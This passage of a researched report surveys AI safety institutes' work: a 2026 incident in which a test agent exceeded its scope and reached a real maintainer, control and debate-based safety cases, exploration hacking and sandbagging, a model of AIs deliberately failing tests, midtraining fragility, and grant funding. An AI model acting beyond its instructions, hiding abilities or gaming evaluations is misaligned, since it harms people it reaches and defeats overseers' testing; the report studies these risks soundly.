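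The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have recognised the simulation, so 29.2% could overstate what it would do to real people. Based on the transcripts and the summer's incidents, the institute still thought it possible that the model would try this outside a simulation. It added that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, and that isolation and monitoring might also be needed. It also acknowledged that its new tests, which use scenarios modelled on past incidents, cannot reveal a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown.

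### What the institute and the developers changed

In August the institute promised three changes to its testing. It would build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in all its other evaluations, and staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It would monitor evaluations as they ran and be able to block actions outside the agent's scope. It would also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and add checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff also began searching past tests for similar behaviour they might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of the technical report.

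On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) described the principle behind the changes, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By then the institute was monitoring evaluations as they ran.

This is a safeguard in the full sense because it currently restrains real agents. It protects people whom the institute's test agents might otherwise reach, such as the maintainer in July. It does nothing to control agents working elsewhere, such as at a bank or a software company, although their operators could copy the approach. However, the institute's tests may now underestimate what some models can do, because an agent without internet access cannot fetch the tools that a real attacker would use.

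OpenAI also promised to review how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access or weaker filters, and to set expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. Anthropic's first public comment, reproduced in Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, stressed that the institute had run the models without their normal safeguards. The company has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test its unreleased models with the cyber filters off. Such rules will probably make testing safer, but they also give the companies more say over how a public body tests their products.

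The Zero Energy test in December gave an early indication of how the new arrangements work. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran the whole test with the internet off. The checks on task design had missed the configuration error that gave the agents a head start. But this time the agents could not reach anyone outside, and the error affected only the test result.

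## What methods for aligning AI has the UK institute developed itself?

In August 2024, nine months after its founding, the UK institute (AISI) began preparing for models that its tests could not show to be safe. AISI wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing what they could not do were enough to rule it out. Much more capable models might need a different argument, and the institute wanted to work out what that argument would look like before it was needed. By 2025, this project had led its researchers from testing into the theory of how to train honest AI.

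### Arguments from inability, and what could replace them

The institute planned to write sketches of safety cases for systems that did not exist yet, concentrating on loss of control. It took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence, which wants one to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already mentioned similar documents in their safety policies. In a sketch, the writers guess at details and mark missing evidence. The institute's staff chose detailed guesses because readers find flaws more easily in a detailed argument than in a vague one.

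The AI Security Institute explained that a safety case has to start from a precise claim about what "safe" means. Its template for cyber attacks applies this to a model that lacks a dangerous ability. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not help an amateur shut down a power company. The developer would list what the attacker has to do, such as finding a weakness, getting in and staying hidden, and then test the model on somewhat easier versions of those tasks. If the model fails even though the testers tried hard to make it succeed, the developer can argue that it would also fail the real tasks. The AI Security Institute called the template a proof of concept, since a full case would also have to show that the developer had a sound safety culture and properly trained staff.

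This argument no longer holds once the model starts passing the tests, as the best models had begun to do on the replication tests by mid-2025. The developer then needs harder tests that models still fail or a different kind of argument.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had described how a developer could next argue that its control measures would hold even if the model tried to defeat them, or that the model could be trusted not to try. The institute has worked on both arguments. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes a sketch of the control argument for an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. A red team plays the part of a misaligned model and tries to get data out. The developer then has to show that the red team drew out the model's full ability, that the controls work as well in use as they did in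 the exercise, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

But the institute does not expect control to be enough for long. In March 2025, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that the gap was growing fast. It said that control methods "don't reliably scale" beyond a certain level of ability, because human auditors can no longer cope. Developers of more capable models would therefore need to align them with human intentions. (AISI's *Our priority research areas* puts both problems, control and alignment, to the outside researchers it funds.)

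### Why the institute started with honesty

In its May 2025 agenda, AISI said there are "no known reliable methods" for stopping a sufficiently capable system from getting round safeguards and causing harm. It decided to work first on making systems honest, because a deceptive system could hide the information its overseers need. People could also use an honest system to research the rest of the alignment problem without fear of sabotage. AISI acknowledged that honesty would not be sufficient, because an honest AI doing research can still be wrong.

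The agenda relies on what the institute calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have a certain property if its training has run its course. Such a guarantee is like a proof that a ball in a bowl will be at the bottom once it stops moving. Somebody still has to check that the ball has stopped and that it is in the right bowl. Similarly, the institute planned to combine proofs about training with experiments on real models. This is less ambitious than proving that a particular system will always behave well, which nobody knows how to do for a large language model, but it could cover situations that testers never thought of.

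### How debate works

Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, but good answers are hard to recognise when the model knows more than the person judging it. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about the answer and a weaker judge decide who won.

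Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. With the usual names Alice and Bob for the two systems, it goes like this:

1. Alice writes a large change to a program and claims that it works.
2. Bob reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. Alice traces through the function to show that the value is right.
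4. Bob picks out a single step, where the function relies on a software library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
5. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs another version.
6. The judge looks up which version the company runs and names the winner.
7. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

The judge never has to understand the whole program, because the two debaters have narrowed the dispute to a fact that anyone can look up. Alice knows that Bob will look for the weakest point, so she should do best by writing code that works and describing it truthfully.

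A debate also examines only a small part of the full argument, because each claim could lead to many counterclaims, each with its own replies, and the debaters follow just one path through them. Irving and his co-authors compared this to Go, where a single game between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were best even though it leaves out almost all the possible games. They proved that honest debate could, in principle, settle questions far too complex for the judge to work out alone, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

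### A safety case for an AI researcher

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025), four institute researchers asked what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research, which is the situation that the institute's sabotage tests simulate.

In the sketch, the company runs two copies of the model. One advises staff but cannot run any code. The other does research in a data centre with no outside connection, working for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The company has trained the model through debate and continues to do so while the model works. Before anyone uses the paper, another copy of the model debates several times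 whether the paper's claims are true, and staff accept the paper only if it passes every time.

The argument that this would be safe has four main claims, and all four lacked important evidence.

| Claim | How a developer might support it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | Results that have stopped improving, and a proof that models of realistic size can play well | Assurance that the model is not holding back, and that ordinary training can find the best strategy in a reasonable time |
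| Playing well means giving correct answers | A proof that a short debate reaches the same verdict as an exhaustive one, and trials with human judges | A tested solution to obfuscated arguments (explained below), and a way to measure or limit the judges' systematic errors |
| The model does not become much less honest at work | Continued training on debates about its daily output | Evidence that training updates come often enough, and any method for work where a single mistake is disastrous |
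| A small share of errors cannot cause disaster | An estimate of how many harmful acts successful sabotage would take | A way to rule out slow sabotage spread over many runs |

Buhl and colleagues considered it a major gap that developers cannot be sure a model is doing its best in training. A model might know a winning counterargument but never use it, so training would never reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, the training counterpart of sandbagging on a test. If both models in a debate held back, the judge would learn very little. The sketch lists several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, including predicting how much a model would gain by trying new strategies, but none was ready to use.

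A hypothetical example illustrates the last claim. If a research agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are bad, it takes at most about 10 bad actions. Sabotage that needed 50 would be very unlikely to succeed in one run. But ten runs could contain up to about 100 bad actions, enough to succeed if the agent could coordinate between runs, so the sketch has the company reset everything between them. The claim would also fail if one false number in a crucial table were enough to mislead the company.

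Buhl and colleagues judged that their argument was "not strong with current techniques". They also doubted that the condition about tolerating errors would hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still thought the design might make it possible to use early, carefully confined systems for research into aligning later ones. The gaps in the sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda.

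### One flaw in a hundred steps

Researchers discovered the obfuscated-argument problem in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The experiments found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no computer can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They worried more about their physics examples,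 where they saw no way to tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

Now suppose that Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, arranged in ten groups of ten. Exactly one step is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither has any idea which step is to blame. Under the original rules, Bob has to choose a group to challenge and then a step within it. His chance of finding the flaw is:

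1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

In the other 99 debates out of 100, the judge examines a sound step and sides with Alice. Bob can object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about an argument with no errors. A company that repeated the debate with a random step each time would need about 300 debates for a 95% chance of examining the flawed step at least once. Checking all 100 steps would take less work.

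An earlier method avoided the problem roughly by checking everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presented a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without enormous computing power, but debaters have to write out their arguments in full. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose much of the saving that made debate attractive.

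### Letting Bob be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced with Georgios Piliouras in June 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then choose a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a statement that the judge can check. Alice earns points when she is right about Bob's errors and loses points when she is wrong. She also earns points at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

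In the 100-step example, Bob begins by giving Alice's conclusion almost no chance of being true, so she gains almost nothing at the start. She presents her ten groups of steps. Bob knows that one group contains the flaw but not which, so he rates each as 90% likely to be sound. Alice picks a group, says that Bob has rated it too low, and splits it into ten steps. Bob rates each step as 99% likely to be sound. Alice picks one and again says that the estimate is too low. The judge finds the step sound 99% of the time, and Alice gains 0.01, the size of Bob's error. The other 1% of the time she has landed on the flaw and loses 0.99. On average she gains:

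0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She would have won 99 debates in 100 with the same argument under the old rules, but under the new ones she cannot benefit from a flaw unless she can find it herself.

The difficulty arises when Alice is honest. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, but a dishonest Bob claims that exactly one is wrong and rates each as 99% likely to be correct. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can catch Bob only in a tiny error, so debates about true and false arguments of this kind look nearly the same and are hard to distinguish by their scores.

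Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can completely overturn the conclusion. ρ is much smaller when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works. At least 20 of the 80 would have to be wrong before most studies no longer supported the drug, so even if Bob spreads his doubts cleverly, he has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong to overturn the result. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study can change the conclusion at most 4% of the time.

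### What the proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest Alice can secure a minimum average score whatever Bob does, provided that her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every question it raises. They also proved that when Alice gives wrong answers, some strategy for Bob keeps her average score low, even if her argument is unstable and neither side can find the flaw. A dishonest answer should therefore not win on average, though an honest one can lose if nobody has a stable argument for it. This is the safer way for the method to err, but it would be of little use if it rejected too many true answers.

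It follows that Alice will usually answer correctly at equilibrium, when neither debater can do much better by changing strategy. In a debate with two levels and ρ equal to 4, the theorem guarantees that she is right on more than 95% of questions only if each assumption holds on all but about one question in 6,400. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a judge could still back the wrong side in a particular debate.

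Stability also determines how many debates are needed before training receives a useful signal. The number grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels, so with ρ equal to 4 and two levels, it is about 16. The 100-step chain, split into ten groups of ten, has a ρ of 10 at each level and needs about 100 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. The new rules stop Alice from winning with a hidden flaw, but they do little to speed up the checking of honest arguments in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand proofs to software that checks them automatically.

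The method may also require a lot of computation from Bob. The proven upper bound on what he needs contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Splitting arguments into very few parts at a time keeps the bound lower but takes more rounds. For example, reducing a 100-step argument to single steps by repeated halving takes seven rounds. The bound describes the worst case, so trained models might need much less computation.

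The first version of the main theorem was wrong. The 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given that others are. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper, found the error and helped correct it. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. Such repairs are common in mathematics, but a developer that had built a safety case on the original theorem would have relied on a faulty proof for months, which is a good reason to have outsiders check such work first.

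### Objections and replies

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on a forum for alignment researchers in a post called *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 experiments and later founded METR, replied that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile. A method that simply refuses to reward anything suspicious does not do that, and she did not think that the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She also found the paper's title slightly misleading. (The title was unchanged in July 2026, though the abstract speaks only of mitigating the problem.)

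Irving agreed with her main point and said that the institute hoped to run more experiments with human participants. Jacob Pfau, another institute researcher, was more positive. He argued that the result should be significant news to the many people who had thought obfuscation allowed false answers to win. Both can be right, because the protocol makes debate safer, but that does not mean debate will be useful. Its usefulness depends on how often people can find stable arguments for the questions they care about, which is an empirical matter. As a hard case, Pfau noted that a researcher's sense that one proof is more natural than another may be reliable, but it is unclear what independent evidence for it would look like.

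Another commenter asked what would happen if the human judge were consistently biased, for example towards believing claims that sound positive. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer every debate towards that weakness. Irving called this a big issue that the protocol does not solve. He said it matters especially for AI-run safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". This seems to be the most serious objection for the institute's own scenario, because random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out over thousands of debates, but training would teach the model to exploit a shared bias.

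Another question was what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or very similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning. The guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger than Bob, so a developer could not safely use an older, more trusted model as Bob to check a much more capable Alice, even though that might seem more cautious.

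### Tests on real models

Experiments on debate are older than the institute's theory and mostly test something simpler. Buhl and colleagues' 2025 review found that debate helped judges reach more accurate answers when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In many of these experiments, only the debaters could read a long text. The benefit had not carried over to experiments in which the judge had the same information, or nearly the same. That is discouraging for the scenario in the safety case, where the AI researcher's advantage would often come from better reasoning about facts that its supervisors can also see.

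Most of the experiments used the same reading-comprehension questions and had debaters go only a few levels deep, so they had little chance of encountering long obfuscated arguments. Irving thought that studies since 2020 had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes recommended running fewer, deeper trials with well-informed judges and requiring debate to produce the right answer very reliably. She thought beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin was too low a standard.

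Prover-estimator debate itself was still awaiting such tests in July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed training experiments with language models as the central open question. They recommended giving the two debaters different roles, asking them for explicit probabilities, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that she always faces a strong opponent. No blog post that UK AISI published up to 26 October 2026 has "debate" in its title. The latest version of the paper lists Irving's affiliation as an organisation called Resolution and notes that he did the work while at the institute, so the institute seems to have lost its leading advocate of debate.

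A developer would be better placed to run the experiments, because training models through debate takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind has direct knowledge of the protocol because it employs Brown-Cohen and Piliouras. Neither the paper nor the safety case sketch names a company that trains its models this way, though companies do not publish everything they try.

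## What did the Alignment Project pay for, and what has come of it?

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays universities, non-profits and companies to study alignment and control. Outside researchers found the error in the institute's debate theorem, and it wants many more outsiders working on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

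### Grants, computing credits and advice

The fund opened with over £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers anywhere in the world. Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, since experiments on large models are expensive. Grant winners could also have an institute researcher advise them as a "sponsor".

Private investors also joined, to back start-ups with something to sell. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that investors would take a share of the company in return, while universities and non-profits would receive ordinary grants. The February 2026 announcements describe grants but no such investments.

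Applicants submitted short proposals by September 2025. Institute staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to pass all five criteria. Shortlisted teams then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a sponsor. Sponsors took no part in the final assessment, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to write.

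The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of the total. About one in eight applications got past the short proposal, and roughly six in ten of those were funded.

The fund had grown to £27 million by then, a mean of £450,000 per project. This figure is rough because the institute did not say whether the total included computing credits. If it included all £5 million of Amazon's credits, the mean cash grant would be about £367,000.

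### Public and company money

| Kind of backer | From July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | The UK institute, two British research funders (UK Research and Innovation and ARIA), the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

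The official announcements give figures for only two of these contributions, Amazon's credits and £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's money is about 21% of the total, nearly half of the £12 million the fund gained after its launch, and enough to pay for about 12 grants of average size.

Companies therefore provided at least a fifth of the £27 million. If the total includes all of Amazon's credits, the companies' share rises to about 39%, before counting anything from Microsoft or Anthropic. The public share is less than about four-fifths, because philanthropies also contributed.

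These sums are large for alignment research. The fund's first £15 million was worth about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But ARIA was already spending £59 million on a single programme, Safeguarded AI, and Quinn, a technology journalist, asked whether safety funding on this scale could keep pace with the industry's growth.

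### Five projects from different fields

Applicants could work on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or on designing systems that don't attempt them. AISI divided these problems into questions for particular disciplines, ranging from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that a mathematician or a psychologist could start with a familiar subject. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

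The most ambitious project the institute has described belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build an AI system, called Scientist AI, that would be safe by design. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.

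Scientist AI also records where its information came from. An ordinary language model that processes a drug advertisement may absorb the claim that the drug works, while a system that recorded the source could instead learn that the manufacturer says it works. LawZero hopes this will also keep the system from picking up bad habits from the people whose writing it learns from.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The result might be a model that does what its developers want, or a simpler one that only appears to. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers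 might be able to estimate in advance how likely each solution is and steer training towards better ones. That is a long way off, because the project first has to show that the method trains large models well.

Two other Stanford projects are more theoretical. Ben Van Roy is writing a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A good model would help developers identify which features of training to worry about before they built anything dangerous. John Duchi leads the other project, in which he, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers often learn those preferences by asking people to rate answers, but people may rate a flattering answer highly without wanting to be flattered.

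The fifth project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, has already produced a paper.

### An economic theory of sandbagging

Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer, for example, can choose rules that lead bidders to reveal how much they would pay. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the same idea to an AI agent whose aims and abilities are unknown. In their September draft, which they describe as preliminary, they credit an Alignment Project grant and thank Jacob Pfau of the institute for his advice.

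They assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. Suppose that a company tests a model and then decides how much freedom to give it. The right action in a given situation is *θ*, the agent takes action *a*, and the company's payoff is:

−(*a* − *θ*)²

Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss. The agent's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias, the distance between its favourite action and the company's. If the right number of crates to order is 100 and *b* is 10, the agent would like to order 110. The company doesn't know the bias or how many actions the agent can take.

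How much testing can achieve depends on how a model's capability relates to its bias. If more capable models are less biased, the company wants to give them more freedom. A capable model would then lose freedom by hiding its capability, and a weak, biased model cannot gain that freedom because it cannot pass the test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case the company does as well as if it had known everything about the model from the start.

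If more capable models are more biased, the company wants to restrict them more tightly. A capable model then does better by deliberately failing the test to get the looser permissions meant for weaker models. Testing therefore gains the company nothing, because it can do no better than give every model the same permissions regardless of their results.

Developers routinely use evaluations to decide what precautions a model needs, so it matters which case they are in, but nobody knows. The institute's cheating study is mildly encouraging because more capable models did not cheat more often, though cheating is only one kind of bad behaviour. The study also casts doubt on the assumption that abilities cannot be faked, and the theory holds only where testers catch the cheating.

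Another result concerns a weak but trusted AI that supervises a stronger one. The weak system does not know the right action and may be biased, but it can see how biased the stronger one is, for instance by reading its reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues show how a designer could offer the supervisor a menu of reward schedules. The menu is designed so that the supervisor always picks a schedule that makes the stronger system choose the human's preferred action, even if the designer does not know the supervisor's bias.

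Everything then depends on the supervisor judging the stronger system's bias correctly, and the July 2026 incident had already made the institute doubt monitors that rely on a model's reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified and hope it will lead to more serious experiments. The paper is best read as a list of conditions for testers to check.

### How 2% of the examples undid the training

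In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined a method that AI companies have begun to study. Developers cannot show a model how to behave in every situation it will meet, so they have to hope it draws the right lesson from a limited number of examples. Alignment midtraining is meant to help. Before the model sees the examples, developers train it on many documents that describe the rules or motives it should have.

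Most of the researchers work at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety non-profit, and the work had grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives each job to a qualified crew that has had few jobs that year, or it can simply choose the cheapest crew. The experiment had three steps:

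1. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained another copy on documents about clerks who seek profit.
2. They fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was right.
3. They tested both copies on cases where the charter and the price pointed to different crews.

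The documents had largely determined which motive each copy acted on. The charter copy followed the charter in 90% of cases, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter copy followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

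A developer could easily include 2% misleading examples by mistake. Companies train models on huge collections of examples from many sources, and a small share may reward exactly what the documents warned against. In conversation, the charter copy trained with the misleading examples discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as the other copy did, so a tester who only interviewed the two models could not have told them apart.

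Midtraining also did little to teach rules that the examples left out. In a further experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the model behaved correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never seen the charter. That is a gain, but a company would want a much higher rate. In a different setting, an invented version of the programming language Python, the models became less likely to follow rules missing from the examples as fine-tuning went on.

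Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in simple settings, and they expect that companies have better unpublished methods. But the drop from 90% to 13% is too large to be a fluke of one run, and the pattern held across three models of different sizes. They conclude that the public evidence does not justify confidence that midtraining can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

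### How much the grants could have produced by December

The institute planned to choose the winners by 19 November 2025 and announced them in February 2026. It recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months and that projects in the fund generally last six to 24. A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have finished in September, and a two-year one would run until early 2028. Some teams also had to hire before they could start.

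Both papers came out in September, which is quick for academic research. There may be others that don't name their funder prominently or are still being written. Two papers are not enough to judge 60 projects, and most of the longer grants are still running. Each team has to send the fund a final report on its findings and their impact. If the institute published these reports, outsiders could see which projects had failed and which had succeeded.

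The fund played a different role in each of the two papers. Baines and colleagues already worked on AI safety and had another funder, so the grant probably let them do more, or do it sooner. Bergemann and Morris are established economists who previously worked on auctions, information and incentives. One of the fund's main aims was to bring people like them into alignment research.

### Companies that pay for research on their own products

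OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell AI systems, so people may suspect that they are paying for research that will suit them. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) links their donations to a wider worry about Britain's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to make its own decisions about technology that foreign companies supply.

OpenAI's answer, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, was that its funding would not "influence the existing process" and would pay for more of the projects that had passed it. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. OpenAI also argued that outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, including research that would matter if today's methods stopped working.

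The Alignment Project's rules make it possible for a company to influence which projects get its money, although there is no evidence that any has. A panel separate from the sponsors assesses the full applications, and the AI Security Institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the start. But the institute's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to a grant. Restrictions on publishing results depend on the funder and are settled case by case.

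Some of the fund's advisers have potential conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter sat on OpenAI's board when he joined the advisory board, and Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's research priorities, and nothing published suggests that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. The field is small, so it would be hard to find qualified advisers without such links, which makes it more important to explain how the panel handles them.

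The midtraining paper is the best evidence so far that company money has not softened the results. Anthropic is one of the fund's backers, and its researchers have published encouraging findings on midtraining, yet the fund paid for a study that found the method fragile. One paper cannot settle the matter, and company influence is more likely to affect which questions are studied than what the answers are. Both of the fund's research problems are about how to make advanced AI behave, not whether companies should build it.

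### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer, and the fund's website still listed this plan in March. By August the institute had written on *The Alignment Project*, its page for the fund, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer further grants to academics. It gave no reason and did not name a successor.

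Three things could have stopped a second round, though no one has confirmed that any of them did. The money may have run out, since the government described the £27 million as available in February but the August page described it as already awarded. Money may be less of an obstacle since the October budget. Ministers were also abolishing the technology department, through whose funding portal teams had applied, and Irving had apparently left.

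The institute's older schemes suggest what a replacement could look like. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which offers universities and non-profits up to £200,000 for work on AI security, and a programme of 20 projects on protecting society from failures in widely used AI systems. A replacement on the Challenge Fund's terms would exclude start-ups, and its largest grant would be less than half the Alignment Project's average.

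Demand for the grants is high. The institute turned down over 700 applications in the first round and told those researchers they could revise their proposals for a later one. Teams that won grants can ask for more money, but the fund does not guarantee it, so a team whose short project found something promising in autumn 2026 may have to look elsewhere for funding to continue.

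## What have the US centre and other countries' institutes contributed?

Most of the research described so far came from the UK institute or people it funded. The US centre has far less money, and its mandate does not mention loss of control. It touched on the subject only while studying other things until October 2026, when it helped write US guidance on agents that act outside their instructions.

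| Work by the US centre | Date | What it examined | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with the UK institute | November and December 2024 | What the models could do before release | Misuse, with some evidence on autonomy |
| Studies of agent hijacking | From January 2025 | Whether outsiders can take over an agent | Security |
| Assessments of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 | Up to July 2026 | How Chinese models compare with American ones | National competition and misuse |
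| Study of cheating | December 2025 | Whether agents' test scores are accurate | Measurement, with some evidence on misalignment |
| Request for advice on agent security | January 2026 | How to protect agents and their surroundings | Security, with misalignment as one of three risks |
| Practices for incidents with agents | October 2026 | What to do when an agent exceeds its instructions | Misalignment and loss of control |

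### What the joint tests measured

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share research, staff and access to models, and to test models jointly. That autumn each ran its own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and they gave Anthropic the findings. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's defences against malicious requests, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by UK AISI and US AISI (the US centre's original name). Three of the four areas mainly concern misuse. The software and AI development tests come closest to autonomy, because they show how much technical work an agent can do alone.

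Staff at the US centre used MLAgentBench, a public set of challenges in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model better or faster. One challenge is to train a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. The agent had five attempts at each of nine challenges, and most attempts finished within four hours. Staff gave it internet access so that it could install software. Giving agents internet access later caused problems in the UK institute's own cyber tests.

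They scored each attempt by how far the agent had moved from a simple starting solution towards the best human one:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) scored agents by how much of the gap between a starting program and the best human entry they closed. If the starting program labels 60% of photographs correctly and the best human entry labels 90%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 50%. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, the previous version 46% and OpenAI's GPT-4o about 23%, but the institutes did not find the difference between the two Sonnets statistically significant. On one challenge, making a language model run faster, the upgraded version scored 10% and the old one 47%.

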